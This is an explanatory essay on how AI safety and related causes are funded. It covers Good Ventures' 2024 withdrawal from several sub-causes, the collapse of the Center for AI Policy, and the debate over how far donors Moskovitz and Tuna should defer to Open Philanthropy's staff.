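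This doesn't show how much goes to groups that mainly lobby. In the United States, those groups often register as 501(c)(4) organizations, which can lobby far more freely than ordinary charities but can't offer donors a tax deduction. One forum user who looked for large Coefficient grants to such groups in 2025 asked others for examples. Others named recipients of more than $1 million, such as the Center for a New American Security and the Tarbell Center, but the user believed all of them were ordinary charities. Coefficient's public database is incomplete, so a short search can't rule out other grants.

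The clearest recent support for raising a public alarm came from Dustin Moskovitz himself. MIRI's December 2025 fundraiser had raised $3.4 million of its $6 million goal, including a $1.6 million match from SFF. Early in 2026 Moskovitz gave MIRI $10 million, more than any single grant Open Philanthropy had recommended for MIRI's research. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) describes the gift as a donation from him and does not give his reasons, so Coefficient's staff may not have been involved. Even so, some of the money behind Good Ventures has reached people who campaign against building superintelligence.

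### The Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) lobbied Congress openly for binding safety rules. By June 2025 it could no longer pay any staff and had stopped operating. Green-Lowe then published the replies he had received from five funders:

- Open Philanthropy praised CAIP's thinking on policy and its progress with policymakers. It still doubted CAIP's political skills, and it thought the lobbying record was too weak to clear an especially high bar for 501(c)(4) groups.
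- Longview wrote that CAIP was doing good work, but that there were more promising policy groups than its donors could fund.
- One SFF recommender had also run out of room after choosing stronger U.S. policy groups. Another admitted to relying mainly on what people in Washington said.
- The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes many smaller grants and has mostly part-time grantmakers, sent a form letter.
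- Macroscopic Ventures gave no reason.

Two managers at the Long-Term Future Fund told Green-Lowe more in private. One, who had worked at CAIP until early 2024, thought that political advocacy in general was unpromising and that CAIP wasn't getting results. The other worried that CAIP confused extinction risk with ordinary software failures and would be less honest in its message to gain influence. Green-Lowe pointed the second manager to three recent articles in which CAIP had plainly stated its fear of extinction, but got no direct answer.

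Only the first of these managers objected to advocacy as a strategy. Longview and the first SFF recommender compared CAIP with other policy groups and preferred the others. Open Philanthropy told Green-Lowe that several advocacy organizations were doing great work and that there weren't enough donors for all of them. Longview did not oppose advocacy in principle, since its staff later wrote in *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* that they had supported U.S. policy advocacy in 2025 as an underfunded priority.

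Green-Lowe instead attributed the funders' choices to their backgrounds and friendships, because he believed he had ruled out every objective reason to prefer research. That inference is hasty, since even if he was right that advocacy deserved more money, funders could have given it to other advocates. His argument about the especially high bar was stronger. Open Philanthropy said the bar was high because few donors were willing to fund such groups, which it attributed to political sensitivities and worse tax treatment. CAIP therefore had to meet a higher standard partly because of its legal form, regardless of its strategy's merits.

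He probably reproduced the letters accurately, since he sent drafts to all five funders a week before publication and made corrections. CAIP's effectiveness is much harder to check. Green-Lowe had an obvious stake in the answer, and the SFF recommender's Washington contacts are anonymous. Another post-mortem of CAIP blamed funders for holding advocacy to an unreasonably high standard, but also blamed internal mistakes, including poor hiring. Open Philanthropy didn't tell him which lobbying results had fallen short or what a successful group would have achieved on CAIP's roughly $2 million.

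An outside evaluator could compare advocacy groups by asking congressional staff which ones had changed staff members' minds or the text of a bill, without revealing which had received grants. If CAIP achieved as much per dollar as the groups that were funded, the funders made a mistake. If it achieved much less, its closure is weak evidence about how funders treat advocacy.

### Whether grantmakers can judge political work

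To support his claim of bias, Green-Lowe surveyed the backgrounds of AI safety grantmakers at the same five funders, using LinkedIn profiles and official biographies. He counted people as political advocacy experts if they had several years of full-time work in politics or government, including at least one job that involved persuading others to take a political position. Policy research at a Washington think tank didn't count. He gave unclear cases half a point and people with roughly a year of political experience 0.15 points.

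He counted one clear expert in advocacy, then added 2.5 for five unclear cases and 1.5 for ten people with minor experience, for a total of 5. For research, he counted 15 people, then added 2.5 for the same five unclear cases and 1.5 for three of the ten with minor experience who had also done substantial research. That makes 19 researchers to 5 advocates, or almost four to one.

The exact ratio depends heavily on his weights. He counted some recent graduates as researchers, left out SFF's anonymous recommenders, and included positions that Longview had not yet filled. But doubling the advocates' total would still leave nearly two researchers for each advocate, so his main finding is fairly secure.

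Green-Lowe thought the imbalance affects grants because researchers understand research better and prefer it without noticing. But if the wider field really has three researchers for every advocate, a funder that hired from it at random would end up with a similar ratio without any bias. A funder that already valued research more would also hire more researchers. A fairer test would be to give the same anonymous proposals to experienced lobbyists and current grantmakers and see whether their rankings differed.

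Green-Lowe acknowledged that most of the funders sometimes consult people with political experience, but objected that many of these advisers were junior, such as people on their first congressional fellowship, and that staff could ignore their advice without consequence. Open Philanthropy had itself warned in 2016 that its approach could leave decisions to an insulated group whose members reinforced one another's views. One grant manager replied to Green-Lowe that public complaints like his could make it harder to recruit the political experts he wanted.

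Green-Lowe also found that, at least among the staff who handled AI safety, almost no one had experience of mainstream philanthropy and no one had worked on grants there. He had spent five years running grant competitions for homelessness services, where judges scored each application against published criteria. He wanted AI safety funders to do the same, but to be free to overrule the scores if they explained why. One grantmaker feared that applicants would game the criteria, for example by holding hundreds of pointless meetings with congressional staff. Green-Lowe answered that funders could score the quality of the meetings too.

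CAIP would have learned much more from published scores about why funders turned it down. The scores would do less to settle the disagreement over strategy, because someone would still have to decide how many points a meeting is worth compared with a research paper. A homeless shelter can count the people who sleep there, but Green-Lowe himself argued that AI governance has no comparable feedback, because nobody can observe how much a grant reduced the chance of catastrophe.

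Green-Lowe was attracted to a common unit called the micro-doom, a one-in-a-million chance of an AI catastrophe. A project that cut the risk by 0.01 percentage points would prevent 100 micro-dooms. The fund manager who had suggested the unit to him later decided that such estimates were too hard to get right and that grantmakers mostly had to rely on judgment. Green-Lowe thought even rough numbers would be better than none.

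The lack of explanation affected researchers as well as advocates. Apart Research, a research group, also complained of limited engagement and shallow reviews from Open Philanthropy. A bias toward researchers would not explain this, which suggests that the staff shortage contributed.

A later staffing change at Coefficient answers some of this criticism. In July 2026 Caleb Watney took over its U.S. AI policy work from Muehlhauser, who had helped recruit him. Watney had co-founded and co-led the Institute for Progress, a think tank working on science, immigration and AI policy, and had earlier worked at three other policy organizations. Coefficient Giving's *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026) praises the institute's record of changing policy, though Coefficient was one of the institute's early funders. Watney knows Washington well, but he has spent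 most of his career in think tanks, so he might count as only half an advocacy expert on Green-Lowe's strict definition.

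## What Good Ventures stopped funding in 2024

Even if Open Philanthropy's staff support a project, it may not be funded if Good Ventures doesn't want to fund that kind of work. In June 2024, Good Ventures ruled out several kinds of work at once without saying which. Grantees, an adviser to another funder and Open Philanthropy itself have since named most of them.

### The announcement

*An update from Good Ventures* (Berger, 2024), posted on June 14, shares the foundation's statement along with Berger's comments. Good Ventures generally planned to keep increasing its giving through Open Philanthropy in its existing focus areas, but it would exit "a handful of sub-causes" within them. These made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking and less than 10% of any one focus area, and it would not close a whole program. It also no longer planned to enter new causes in the near term by default.

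Good Ventures said it made the decision because rapid expansion had taken too much of its leaders' time and energy. It had already notified the grantees who would be affected first. It said the decision did not reflect the value of those groups' work, that it was very likely passing up significant opportunities, and that it hoped other donors would take some of them.

Good Ventures also wrote that it, not Open Philanthropy's staff, had made the decision. Funders rarely say so plainly who refused. Berger apologized to the grantees for the unpleasant surprise and for Open Philanthropy's part in failing to foresee it.

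He also said Open Philanthropy would now set a higher bar for any grant that might use up Good Ventures' limited bandwidth, meaning the attention and energy its leaders can spend standing behind grants. A group could therefore find it harder to get money even if it worked in none of the abandoned areas.

### Reconstructing the list

Readers almost immediately asked for a list of the sub-causes, but Good Ventures did not publish one. In the discussion under Berger's post, Moskovitz wrote that he preferred to disclose less because people used any extra detail as a new point of attack. The Navigation Fund, a newer foundation, later offered temporary support to animal groups that had lost their funding. According to a comment under *Update on the wild animal welfare funding landscape*, the fund hadn't named all the groups because at least one feared bad publicity.

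The list below therefore comes from other people. Berger gave one example, and Wild Animal Initiative, which conducts and funds research on the welfare of wild animals, wrote about its own loss of funding. For AI, the fullest account is Todd's December 2024 post, which sorted the exits into four categories that he noted were his own and not the foundation's.

| Kind of work | Who named it | What they reported |
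|---|---|---|
| Digital minds (whether AI systems could have morally relevant interests) | Berger | Staff were interested in exploring it as a new area, but Good Ventures did not plan to fund it |
| Wild animal welfare | Wild Animal Initiative | Current grants would run out and no new ones would follow |
| Farmed invertebrates | A Rethink Priorities employee | Good Ventures had paid for recent work on shrimp and farmed insects |
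| Gene editing, apparently of animals | One forum commenter | No details |
| Republican-leaning think tanks | Todd | "Many" of them, such as the Foundation for American Innovation |
| "Post-alignment" work | Todd | Digital minds again, and the regulation of explosive economic growth |
| The rationality community | Todd | LessWrong, Lightcone, CFAR, SPARC and MIRI |
| High school outreach | Todd | Groups such as Non-trivial |
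| Macrostrategy and futurism | Open Philanthropy, in October 2025 | Named only when Good Ventures became more open to it |

"Post-alignment" work addresses problems that would remain even if AI systems reliably did what their developers wanted. The rationality community is a loose network of people who try to reason more accurately, many of whom worried about AI long before it was a common concern. LessWrong is its main online forum. CFAR runs workshops on reasoning, and SPARC is a summer program for talented high school students. Macrostrategy is research on the largest questions about humanity's long-term future.

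The evidence that Good Ventures stopped funding an area is strongest for wild animal welfare. Wild Animal Initiative learned of the exit as a grantee, and the public grant record agrees with its account. Good Ventures' *New York University — Wild Animal Welfare Program (2024)* (2024) describes a $200,000 award from July 2024 as an "exit grant". For invertebrates, there is also Moskovitz's remark that he had considered insect welfare for a long time without becoming convinced that it deserved money ahead of chickens, cows or pigs. Only one person mentioned gene editing, and another reader who asked for the source of the list got no public answer.

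Good Ventures' decision not to fund work on digital minds is just as well documented. Berger described the field as a potential new focus area, so the decision was part of the choice to stop entering new causes rather than an exit from an established program. Groups could still lose money they had been counting on. The Rethink Priorities employee thought the change had cost that organization significant funding for work on digital sentience, but called the estimate speculative.

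Todd's work for SFF gave him a good view of which groups were short of money, and later statements support parts of his account. In a November 2024 comment about right-of-center policy advocacy, Muehlhauser described something narrower than a ban on Republican-leaning think tanks, but Todd himself wrote only that the foundation had stopped funding many of them. Lightcone reported its own exclusion. For high school outreach, the public evidence is mostly Todd's word.

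### Groups that went unfunded for other reasons

Todd also listed groups that Good Ventures wasn't funding, or wasn't fully funding, for reasons unrelated to the exits. He thought there were probably more than 20 AI policy think tanks outside the United States, and many did not want to appear influenced by an American organization. The list also included political campaigns, which foundations can't contribute to, and nuclear security, which was not an official cause area because it was less cost-effective on average than AI work.

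Good Ventures did fund technical safety nonprofits such as FAR AI, but Todd thought it probably gave them too little, partly because Open Philanthropy had trouble hiring. Most agent foundations work is also on this second list, so MIRI's old research program could have lost its funding even if Good Ventures had never stopped funding the rationality community.

Critics sometimes combine the two lists, which makes the exits look larger than they were. Todd noted that METR, for example, had received no recent money from Open Philanthropy. But Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone and is one of Open Philanthropy's harshest critics, wrote that METR had been trying to avoid that money because of conflicts of interest.

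Habryka also produced a much longer list of people and institutions that he believed could no longer get funding from Open Philanthropy. He labeled the list speculation, and later explained that he meant funding for the work that those listed considered most important. One entry, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had already closed. The list is useful as a well-connected critic's impression of what the funder had come to dislike, but it isn't a record of groups that Good Ventures had dropped.

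### What grantees heard, and how long the money lasted

Open Philanthropy confirmed that it would pay out the rest of a $6 million grant to Wild Animal Initiative covering July 2023 to June 2026, but would make no further grants to the group or to any new wild animal project. That gave the group about two years to adjust, which it described as "just enough time to not panic". Several sources told the group that Open Philanthropy still considered its work effective and the cause important, but that the foundation's board had chosen to concentrate on fewer causes.

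New York University's wild animal program had less time because its $200,000 exit grant extended its Open Philanthropy funding only to August 2025, a little over a year after the announcement.

One commenter thought a funder leaving a whole field should be especially patient, and compared the exits to a mass layoff. If a hundred people with the same skills lose their jobs in the same town, each of them will find it much harder to get another than if only one had been laid off. Several groups in one small field would likewise have to approach the same few donors at once. The funder may also have encouraged these groups to grow.

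Lightcone lost funding in two stages. Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure general support 2023* (2023) records two grants totaling $2.96 million over two years, with $2.59 million for LessWrong and exploratory work on new projects and a $370,000 exit grant for everything else Lightcone did. Habryka recalled that after six months of delays, Open Philanthropy told him "out of the blue" that it wouldn't fund anything except LessWrong. It had never asked how much money he wanted for the other projects.

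Open Philanthropy's staff had withdrawn from some of Lightcone's projects in 2023, about a year before the June 2024 announcement. Good Ventures then ruled out funding LessWrong as well. Rufus Pollock's *What Lightcone Infrastructure's financial crunch tells us about the effective altruism community's ecosystem and funding* quotes Lightcone telling its donors that Good Ventures would accept no future recommendations to fund it. Lightcone added that, as far as it knew, most of Open Philanthropy's staff working on AI safety and existential risk still thought LessWrong was well worth funding. If so, Good Ventures made this decision against the staff's advice.

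People disagreed about whether Open Philanthropy could still help the groups that Good Ventures had dropped. One anonymous commenter believed that staff had been told to stop the work, with no suggestion that they look for another donor. Berger replied that Open Philanthropy was open to recommending grants in these areas to other donors, and pointed out that his original post had invited them to get in touch.

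### Sub-causes or a blacklist

Habryka objected to how Good Ventures had described its decision. He argued that if a funder only leaves a sub-cause, an organization should still be able to get money for its other work. Lightcone could no longer receive any money from Good Ventures, even for its work on AI safety, which the foundation still wanted to support. He concluded that the foundation had blacklisted certain methods, associations and conclusions, including those of people who shared its aims.

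Moskovitz took this as an accusation of lying. He answered that he really was reducing the number of areas he had to take responsibility for. He had first tried to remove individual problem grants, an approach he called "a scalpel", but he couldn't predict well enough at the time of a grant how the project would turn out, and he couldn't know every grantee personally. He therefore needed to make broad cuts to remove enough of the areas causing trouble, and he accepted that some valuable projects would lose funding.

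Habryka thanked him for the explanation and said he would not have called the announcement a lie. He still thought it should have made the blacklist clearer.

By that point the two men agreed on most of the facts, and the better word depends on which area the foundation stopped funding. "Sub-cause" is a fair description of wild animal welfare, since the foundation dropped a subject and anyone could tell which projects were about it. According to a reply under Berger's post, the total budget for farm animal welfare would stay the same, and the money would move to other strategies within that program. "Sub-cause" fits the rationality community badly, because LessWrong is a website and SPARC is a summer program, and they mainly share a circle of people and a way of thinking.

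Most foundations decline to fund some methods or communities without anyone calling it a blacklist. Habryka's use of the word is accurate if doing some excluded work made an organization ineligible for funding even for its other work. He wrote that several Open Philanthropy employees had confirmed this rule, with occasional exceptions if the excluded work was a very small part of what a group did. Besides Lightcone, he named SPARC, a similar European program called ESPR, and community-building groups in the Czech Republic.

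His account of what the employees told him is secondhand, and the policy had cost him a great deal of money. But Moskovitz's defense of broad strokes makes the account more believable. If Good Ventures made a grant between June 2024 and October 2025 for, say, a technical safety project at an organization that also studied digital minds, that would be good evidence against a strict version of the rule.

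The distinction also affects groups that never lost a grant. A research group can try a study of digital minds if it risks only the funding for that project, but if it risks all its funding and nobody has published the boundaries, the safest choice is to avoid anything that might be near them. Habryka said that several organizations had received strong hints to this effect. Based on his reports, Moskovitz accepted that his own decisions had had a chilling effect, which he said he hadn't intended and would try to reduce.

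### Why less than 5% could be most of a field

Good Ventures measured the areas it stopped funding as a share of its own giving, but a grantee cares about what share of its field's money came from Good Ventures.

In a hypothetical case, a foundation gives $500 million a year, including $100 million to one focus area. Within that area, it gives $6 million to a small field, and all other donors together give the field $2 million. If the foundation leaves the field, it cuts its total giving by 1.2% and its giving to the focus area by 6%, but the field loses 75% of its income. The other donors would have to quadruple their giving to replace that money. The foundation could leave four such fields, each in a different focus area, and still cut less than 5% of its total giving.

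Wild Animal Initiative lost about $2 million a year from Open Philanthropy, a small sum for Good Ventures but roughly half of the group's budget. It had already raised less from other donors in 2023 than in 2022. The loss also affected university scientists whom Good Ventures had never funded directly, because the group planned to cut its grants to them from $2 million to $670,000 in 2025. It had also expected Open Philanthropy to start paying for new projects in the field, perhaps including a trial of fertility control for city rats.

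The 5% figure excludes losses from deciding never to enter a promising area, because it covers only work that Good Ventures was already funding. Digital minds could have become a large program, but ruling that out doesn't change the foundation's percentages.

To estimate the effect on AI groups, Todd guessed that many organizations on his lists could reach only about 25% of the philanthropic money for AI safety. In the SFF round he worked on, he thought they faced a funding bar 1.5 to 3 times higher than other groups did. SFF had planned to give $5 million to $15 million in that round but gave over $19 million in response to what Todd considered unusually attractive opportunities. His estimates are rough personal judgments, and they cover both groups that Good Ventures had dropped and groups that lacked money for other reasons.

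Open Philanthropy's staff could also have lost more than the dollar figure suggests if the excluded grants were among those they valued most. Habryka offered to bet that a staff survey would show this. Berger agreed that the staff could no longer make a "non-trivial" share of their most valuable grants, but he considered it a judgment call whether the change was huge.

### What Good Ventures reopened

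On October 1, 2025, Open Philanthropy announced a partial reversal in a comment under Berger's original post. Good Ventures was now open to supporting digital minds work that staff recommended. It would also consider a wider range of right-of-center AI policy work and a couple of smaller areas, such as macrostrategy and futurism, but only case by case for now. Staff hoped to develop clearer rules later.

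The comment is also some of the best evidence about the original exits. Good Ventures could become more open to these areas only if it had restricted them before, so Open Philanthropy in effect confirmed three entries on the reconstructed list. The comment did not mention wild animals, invertebrates, the rationality community or high school outreach.

Open Philanthropy didn't regard this as a huge change in practice, because it could already take promising projects to other donors. Berger described 2024 as the year it finally began supporting other funders at scale. By 2025, the money it directed from donors other than Good Ventures had more than doubled, according to Coefficient Giving. A group that Good Ventures rejected now had a better chance of getting a grant through Open Philanthropy's staff.

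Researchers on digital minds reacted cautiously. *Digital minds in 2025*, a review of the year in the field, reported only that Good Ventures "appears now open" to funding such work. Open Philanthropy had not yet decided which team would handle it or whether to invite applications. In 2026, Longview issued a public call, *Request for Proposals: Research and Applied Work on Digital Minds*, which offered project grants and fellowships on the possible consciousness, moral status and legal position of AI systems and closed on July 24. The call shows that the subject had become easier to fund, but not how much Good Ventures was contributing.

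It is harder to tell whether Good Ventures' pause on new causes has ended. Coefficient launched two new funds in 2025, one for abundance and growth and the other for economic growth around the world. In March 2026 Berger wrote that Good Ventures was eager to give faster, and that he did not want Coefficient to lose its willingness to bet on neglected and sometimes weird topics. This suggests more willingness to expand than in 2024. But Coefficient now raises money from many donors, so a new fund doesn't necessarily mean Good Ventures has entered a new cause.

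Moskovitz's $10 million gift to MIRI in early 2026 raises a similar difficulty, since MIRI is on Todd's list of rationality groups that Good Ventures stopped funding. But Moskovitz made the gift personally, and he may have made an exception for MIRI's new campaign against superintelligence without changing his mind about LessWrong, Lightcone or CFAR.

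## The donors' own judgment and the staff's

Good Ventures left these areas even though many of its advisers would have stayed in them. Moskovitz acknowledged this in the June 2024 discussion under Berger's announcement, where he told Habryka that, as far as he knew, Open Philanthropy hadn't fired anyone over the change, so "a lot of the individuals who work there definitely agree with you". A living donor can still direct or veto the use of the money, so a grant can clear the funding bar and have the support of everyone who investigates it, yet fail because the donor doesn't want to make it.

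Hardly anyone in that discussion disputed Moskovitz and Tuna's right to refuse. People disagreed about how far the couple should defer to staff who study a field full time, and whether the staff had a fair chance to change the couple's minds.

### How the donors delegated, and took some of it back

Berger (2024) recalled in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* that in the very early days, Open Philanthropy's grant approval process was an email to Tuna. By 2016 a grant needed two approvals. Karnofsky explained in *Our Progress in 2016 and Plans for 2017* that a "recommended" grant was one an investigator had proposed and he and Tuna had approved.

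Karnofsky hoped to loosen this arrangement. In an essay on grantmaking that year, he wrote that he eventually wanted the person who knew most about a cause to largely determine its strategy and grants. He named Chloe Cockburn for criminal justice reform and Lewis Bollard for farm animal welfare. Senior people would question these specialists closely at first, then less as trust grew. He thought decisions reached by compromise among many people would probably be reasonable but rarely outstanding. Karnofsky (2016) also wrote in *Evolution of my views on potential risks of advanced artificial intelligence* that Open Philanthropy had deliberately designed its process to give major weight to the views of individual leaders and program officers.

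The staff did gain a lot of freedom. Berger wrote in March 2024 that the staff had recently been making some decisions autonomously, and Moskovitz later said of the same years, "I deferred for a really long time, until it became too much." Neither said how many recommendations the couple had turned down, and Coefficient's 99.5% figure excludes any recommendations the staff held back.

By the time of Berger's March 2024 review, the donors were becoming more involved again. Tuna had recently been keener to engage, and Moskovitz had just published an essay on philanthropy and moral uncertainty. Berger warned that the couple's input would now be reflected in some decisions that staff would once have made alone. He called the couple's deference to staff appropriate and expected it to continue. Good Ventures announced its exits less than three months later.

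The review had therefore given a vague warning. One reader asked Berger at the time for concrete examples of the couple's influence, and reported in June that he had received no answer. Berger was more direct a year later, in his review of 2024. He wrote that the division of grants among causes reflected his leadership team's "unconstrained recommendations" less than it used to, and that it had never reflected them perfectly. He was referring partly to the growing number of other donors, who had their own preferences.

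### Moskovitz's reasons

Many readers concluded from Moskovitz's comments that he was worried about bad publicity. He became frustrated with their summaries and asked them to quote him instead. He called "PR risk" "an unnecessarily narrow mental frame" and said that energy, attention, stress and political influence were also "more finite than capital". He didn't deny that reputation was one consideration.

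Habryka guessed that "limited capacity" was a euphemism, and that the couple didn't think the abandoned work was valuable. Moskovitz replied, "I generally believe they are all valuable (in expectation anyway)." But a favorable estimate wasn't enough for him, because he spent some energy on almost every cause area, and "if I am lacking conviction, that is a harder expenditure". The cuts fell "somewhere in the intersection of low conviction + highest pain potential".

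He gave an example of each kind of burden. The couple's national political work made him anxious about retribution, but he believed in it and carried on. He lacked that conviction about insect welfare, which took little money, but he saw more and more small areas like it. As Good Ventures expanded, he found that "each area on the margin had some element of this problem". He admitted that he had not predicted this while the foundation was growing. Money had seemed almost unlimited, and "we assumed all the other inputs were ~infinite too".

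This helps explain why a donor might drop work that costs little and that he thinks is good. If every area took ten hours of a donor's attention each year, whatever its budget, each hour would support $5 million of grants in a $50 million area but only $200,000 in a $2 million area. The small area would have to do 25 times as much good per dollar to justify the same attention. In practice, the attention required varies widely, and a quiet area may take none while a controversial one can take a month.

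One commenter asked what made research on digital minds more demanding than technical AI safety. Moskovitz had offered an explanation but withdrew it because he thought readers had misunderstood what he was affirming. He later wrote that he saw digital minds "as within the circle of moral concern" and hoped another funder would support the research and help explain it to the public. He said that, at Good Ventures, he felt "more than fully occupied with AI Safety."

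Moskovitz also felt responsible for what his money paid for, whether or not anyone else blamed him. "I do want agency over our grants," he wrote. He was tired of seeing someone he loathed get an audience, "only to discover I paid for the platform". Another commenter suggested that he was thinking like a virtue ethicist, who values taking responsibility for its own sake and not only for its results, and so didn't want to keep funding things he couldn't endorse. Moskovitz said this described some of his reasons but not all of them.

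Moskovitz's last reason was that he did not "sufficiently trust" the judgment of Open Philanthropy's staff. Habryka had urged him to let Open Philanthropy judge whether Lightcone's work reduced AI risk, or to evaluate it himself if he had the time. Moskovitz answered that "if I have the time is precisely the problem" and that he had "disagreed with the specific outcomes on too many occasions to trust by default".

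Moskovitz didn't list the outcomes, so this reason is hard to assess. Staff may have misjudged what grantees would do, in which case Open Philanthropy needed better investigators or closer monitoring. Or they may have predicted it well enough and decided the good was worth the trouble. Moskovitz, who had to live with more of the trouble, may have disagreed, and more expertise would not settle that disagreement.

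### Who should have the last word

The simplest argument for the donors is that they have a right to decide how to spend their own money, but they can still decide unwisely. One commenter pointed out that many large donors are spending their own money, and thought all of them should probably receive more evaluation and criticism.

A better argument is that donors still bear the consequences of decisions they delegate. Someone suggested that Good Ventures give a large, one-time endowment to an independent grantmaker, so that Good Ventures could say it had no control over later choices. Moskovitz had once proposed this himself, but his team told him it was naive to expect critics to accept that excuse, and he came to agree. Habryka also thought the donors would still be blamed, but he supported an endowment because its managers would be free to disagree with the donors. Moskovitz said he might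 return to the idea if finding enough other donors proved impossible.

Another commenter first thought that something had gone wrong, but became more optimistic after reading Moskovitz's explanations. This commenter felt that projects should be funded by people who wholeheartedly believe in them, and thought the best projects in each area would probably attract such people if Good Ventures withdrew, though some great ones might get hurt.

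Grantees also have reason to want a donor who is convinced their work is worth funding. A donor who defers to staff without being persuaded may fund a group for years and then stop suddenly, after the group has hired people and given up other plans. The phrase "until it became too much" describes this kind of support. An early refusal would have harmed some groups less than years of grants followed by an exit.

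The first argument for deferring to program staff is that they know the applicants and have read the proposals. Moskovitz didn't claim to judge each project better than they did, and his broad cuts probably excluded some projects he would have liked.

Open Philanthropy tries to make the last dollar in each area do about as much good as the last dollar in any other. If a donor excludes an area for reasons outside that comparison, the excluded projects may be better than the ones that replace them. One commenter knew people who treated Open Philanthropy's budget split as a research conclusion to apply to their own money or time. Those people would unknowingly be copying the couple's preferences. The commenter wanted Open Philanthropy to say more often that some of its priorities reflected the private opinions of its donors and executives.

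Staff can also treat applicants more predictably, at least if they publish their criteria and apply them the same way each year. An applicant can respond to doubts about its budget or plans but can do much less about a donor's lack of enthusiasm, especially if nobody mentions it.

Tuna has since given a good argument for deferring to staff. She told Stanford PACS in 2026 that for most of her time in philanthropy she cared most about global health and development. Good Ventures began funding AI safety in 2015, and she was glad people were working on it but didn't fully feel their urgency. She changed her mind as AI progressed and as she came to trust the colleagues closest to the evidence. She now considers it important to let "the people with the deepest understanding" set direction, even when the direction they choose is less intuitive to her.

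If Tuna had insisted on personal conviction in 2015, Good Ventures might have missed a field that Moskovitz now says is more than enough to occupy it fully. But she chose an example that she thinks turned out well, and she may regret others. Her principle is also hard to reconcile with the 2024 decision not to fund digital minds, which staff wanted to explore as a new area. The exits don't come up in the interview. Tuna may have become more willing to defer since that decision, or she may mean that staff should lead within the areas she and Moskovitz have accepted.

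The couple's power over the staff comes only partly from formal authority. Moskovitz wrote that his apparent control came from the lack of other funders, not from Open Philanthropy's structure. He said he would be happy to leave the board or enlarge it to dilute his vote. Neither step would have changed much in 2024, when other donors supplied only about 15% of the funds.

Habryka doubted that more donors would make the staff independent. He expected them to keep Moskovitz's preferences in mind even when they advised someone else, because anything Open Philanthropy did could reflect on him. He thought that if a donor with more than about $200 million appeared, some of the staff should leave and start a separate organization. Someone else found this too pessimistic, and guessed that many think tanks had started with one funder and later built their own reputations and advised many others.

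### Good bets that look bad at first

In a 2016 essay, Karnofsky defended what he called hits-based giving, in which a few enormous successes make up for many failures, as in venture capital. He compared a $1 million grant that would certainly prevent 500 premature deaths with another of the same size that would have a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. He regarded them as equally promising because each would prevent 500 deaths on average.

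He then argued against several rules that would make sense elsewhere. Open Philanthropy should not require strong evidence or a high chance of success, and it should be willing to side with a minority of experts. It shouldn't go to great lengths to avoid controversy, because the best opportunities are often the ones that other funders avoid. His example was the early research on the contraceptive pill, which was a highly controversial subject. By one historian's account, the philanthropist Katharine McCormick was the research's only funder at a crucial stage.

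He also didn't expect his staff to be able to justify every grant fully in writing. He feared that if they thought about the public explanation too early, they would avoid projects supported by complicated arguments. This was one reason to leave the public write-up until after approval.

Karnofsky probably wouldn't have left an area in 2016 partly because of its "pain potential". But his argument is mostly about wasted money, which a big success can make up for because a funder can count both in lives saved. A donor's stress doesn't cancel out in the same way. If one grantee wins a Nobel Prize, the donor still has to spend the weekend answering questions about another. In a later LessWrong discussion, one reader tentatively interpreted Moskovitz as not trusting that the good and bad would "essentially balance out somehow".

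Karnofsky did leave some room for this concern by advising grantmakers to be more cautious when a misguided project could do a lot of damage. A donor could accept the rest of the essay and still decide that the worst case for some grants was too bad.

Under hits-based giving, staff expect most of their grants to disappoint, so it would be a mistake for a donor to lose confidence in them merely because many projects failed. But Moskovitz objected to things that grantees had done, not to failures such as vaccines that didn't work, and the essay gives no reason to expect objectionable conduct often. If that conduct kept surprising him, he had some grounds to doubt that the staff could foresee it.

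Open Philanthropy's leaders had also become more cautious by then. In March 2024 Berger still wanted to make large bets that could fail "even in embarrassing ways", and he worried that concern about reputation can paralyze an organization. But he also regretted not objecting to a grant for Wytham Abbey, an event venue in Oxford, and wanted a higher bar for projects that might look profligate. Some of the restraint that critics attribute to Moskovitz may therefore have come from Open Philanthropy's staff. One anonymous commenter, citing conversations with people who dealt with Open Philanthropy's leaders, suspected that at least some of the leaders also wanted to drop the areas that Good Ventures left. Berger maintained that Good Ventures had made the decision and had not deferred to Open Philanthropy on the costs and benefits.

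Karnofsky also described his ideal grant, in which a trusted specialist is very excited about someone whose approach few others appreciate. The idea first strikes Karnofsky as surprising and perhaps strange or unattractive. He questions the specialist about everything that could go wrong and finds that they have already thought carefully about his objections. A grant like this depends on a long conversation between the specialist and whoever has the power to reject it.

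### Whether staff could argue for exceptions

Habryka claims that such conversations had become too rare. In a 2025 podcast episode, *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me*, he told Timothy Telleen-Lawton and a co-host that Moskovitz had become more concerned about his reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024. After that, Habryka said, a project had to be good and pose an obviously low risk to Moskovitz's reputation. The low risk had to be obvious because Open Philanthropy's employees had too little contact with Good Ventures to pitch exceptions.

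Open Philanthropy declined to record its own episode and sent a written response, which the hosts linked to and read out at the end. The hosts called their episode "pretty one sided" and said Habryka was unhappy about this too.

The word "obviously" makes a large difference. A hypothetical example shows how the filter would work. Staff want to fund 100 projects, of which 60 are plainly acceptable to the donors. The other 40 look doubtful from a short description, but the donors would accept 30 of them after hearing the full case.

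| | Staff can argue for doubtful projects | Staff can't |
|---|---|---|
| Projects recommended to the donors | 100 | 60 |
| Projects the donors refuse | 10 | 0 |
| Projects funded | 90 | 60 |
| Share of recommendations accepted | 90% | 100% |

In the second case the donors never refuse anything, yet 40 projects get no money. The donors would have rejected only ten of these and gladly funded the other 30, so both they and those 30 applicants lose out. An outsider would therefore see a very high acceptance rate if Habryka were right, but also if staff simply understood the donors well.

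Actual practice is probably somewhere in between. Staff who can bring only a few doubtful projects a year to Good Ventures will choose the ones they care about most or expect to get approved. A small grant to an unfamiliar applicant is unlikely to be among them. The investigator may not start work on it, and then nobody at Good Ventures will hear of it.

Some of the public evidence fits Habryka's account. Moskovitz said he didn't work out of Open Philanthropy's office, and he accepted that Habryka had a better sense than he did of what its staff felt and believed. Berger had announced a higher bar for grants that could take up Good Ventures' limited bandwidth, which gave staff a reason to ask for fewer exceptions. More than a year later, Open Philanthropy still hoped to develop "clearer parameters" for what Good Ventures would support.

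Other evidence suggests that staff could bring unusual cases to the donors. Berger reported in early 2024 that he was working more closely with Tuna and Moskovitz than before, so at least one person could do so. This doesn't fully answer Habryka, who was talking about employees in general, but a program officer could presumably take a strong case to Berger. And when Good Ventures reopened some areas in October 2025, it agreed to consider several of them case by case, which requires someone to present the cases.

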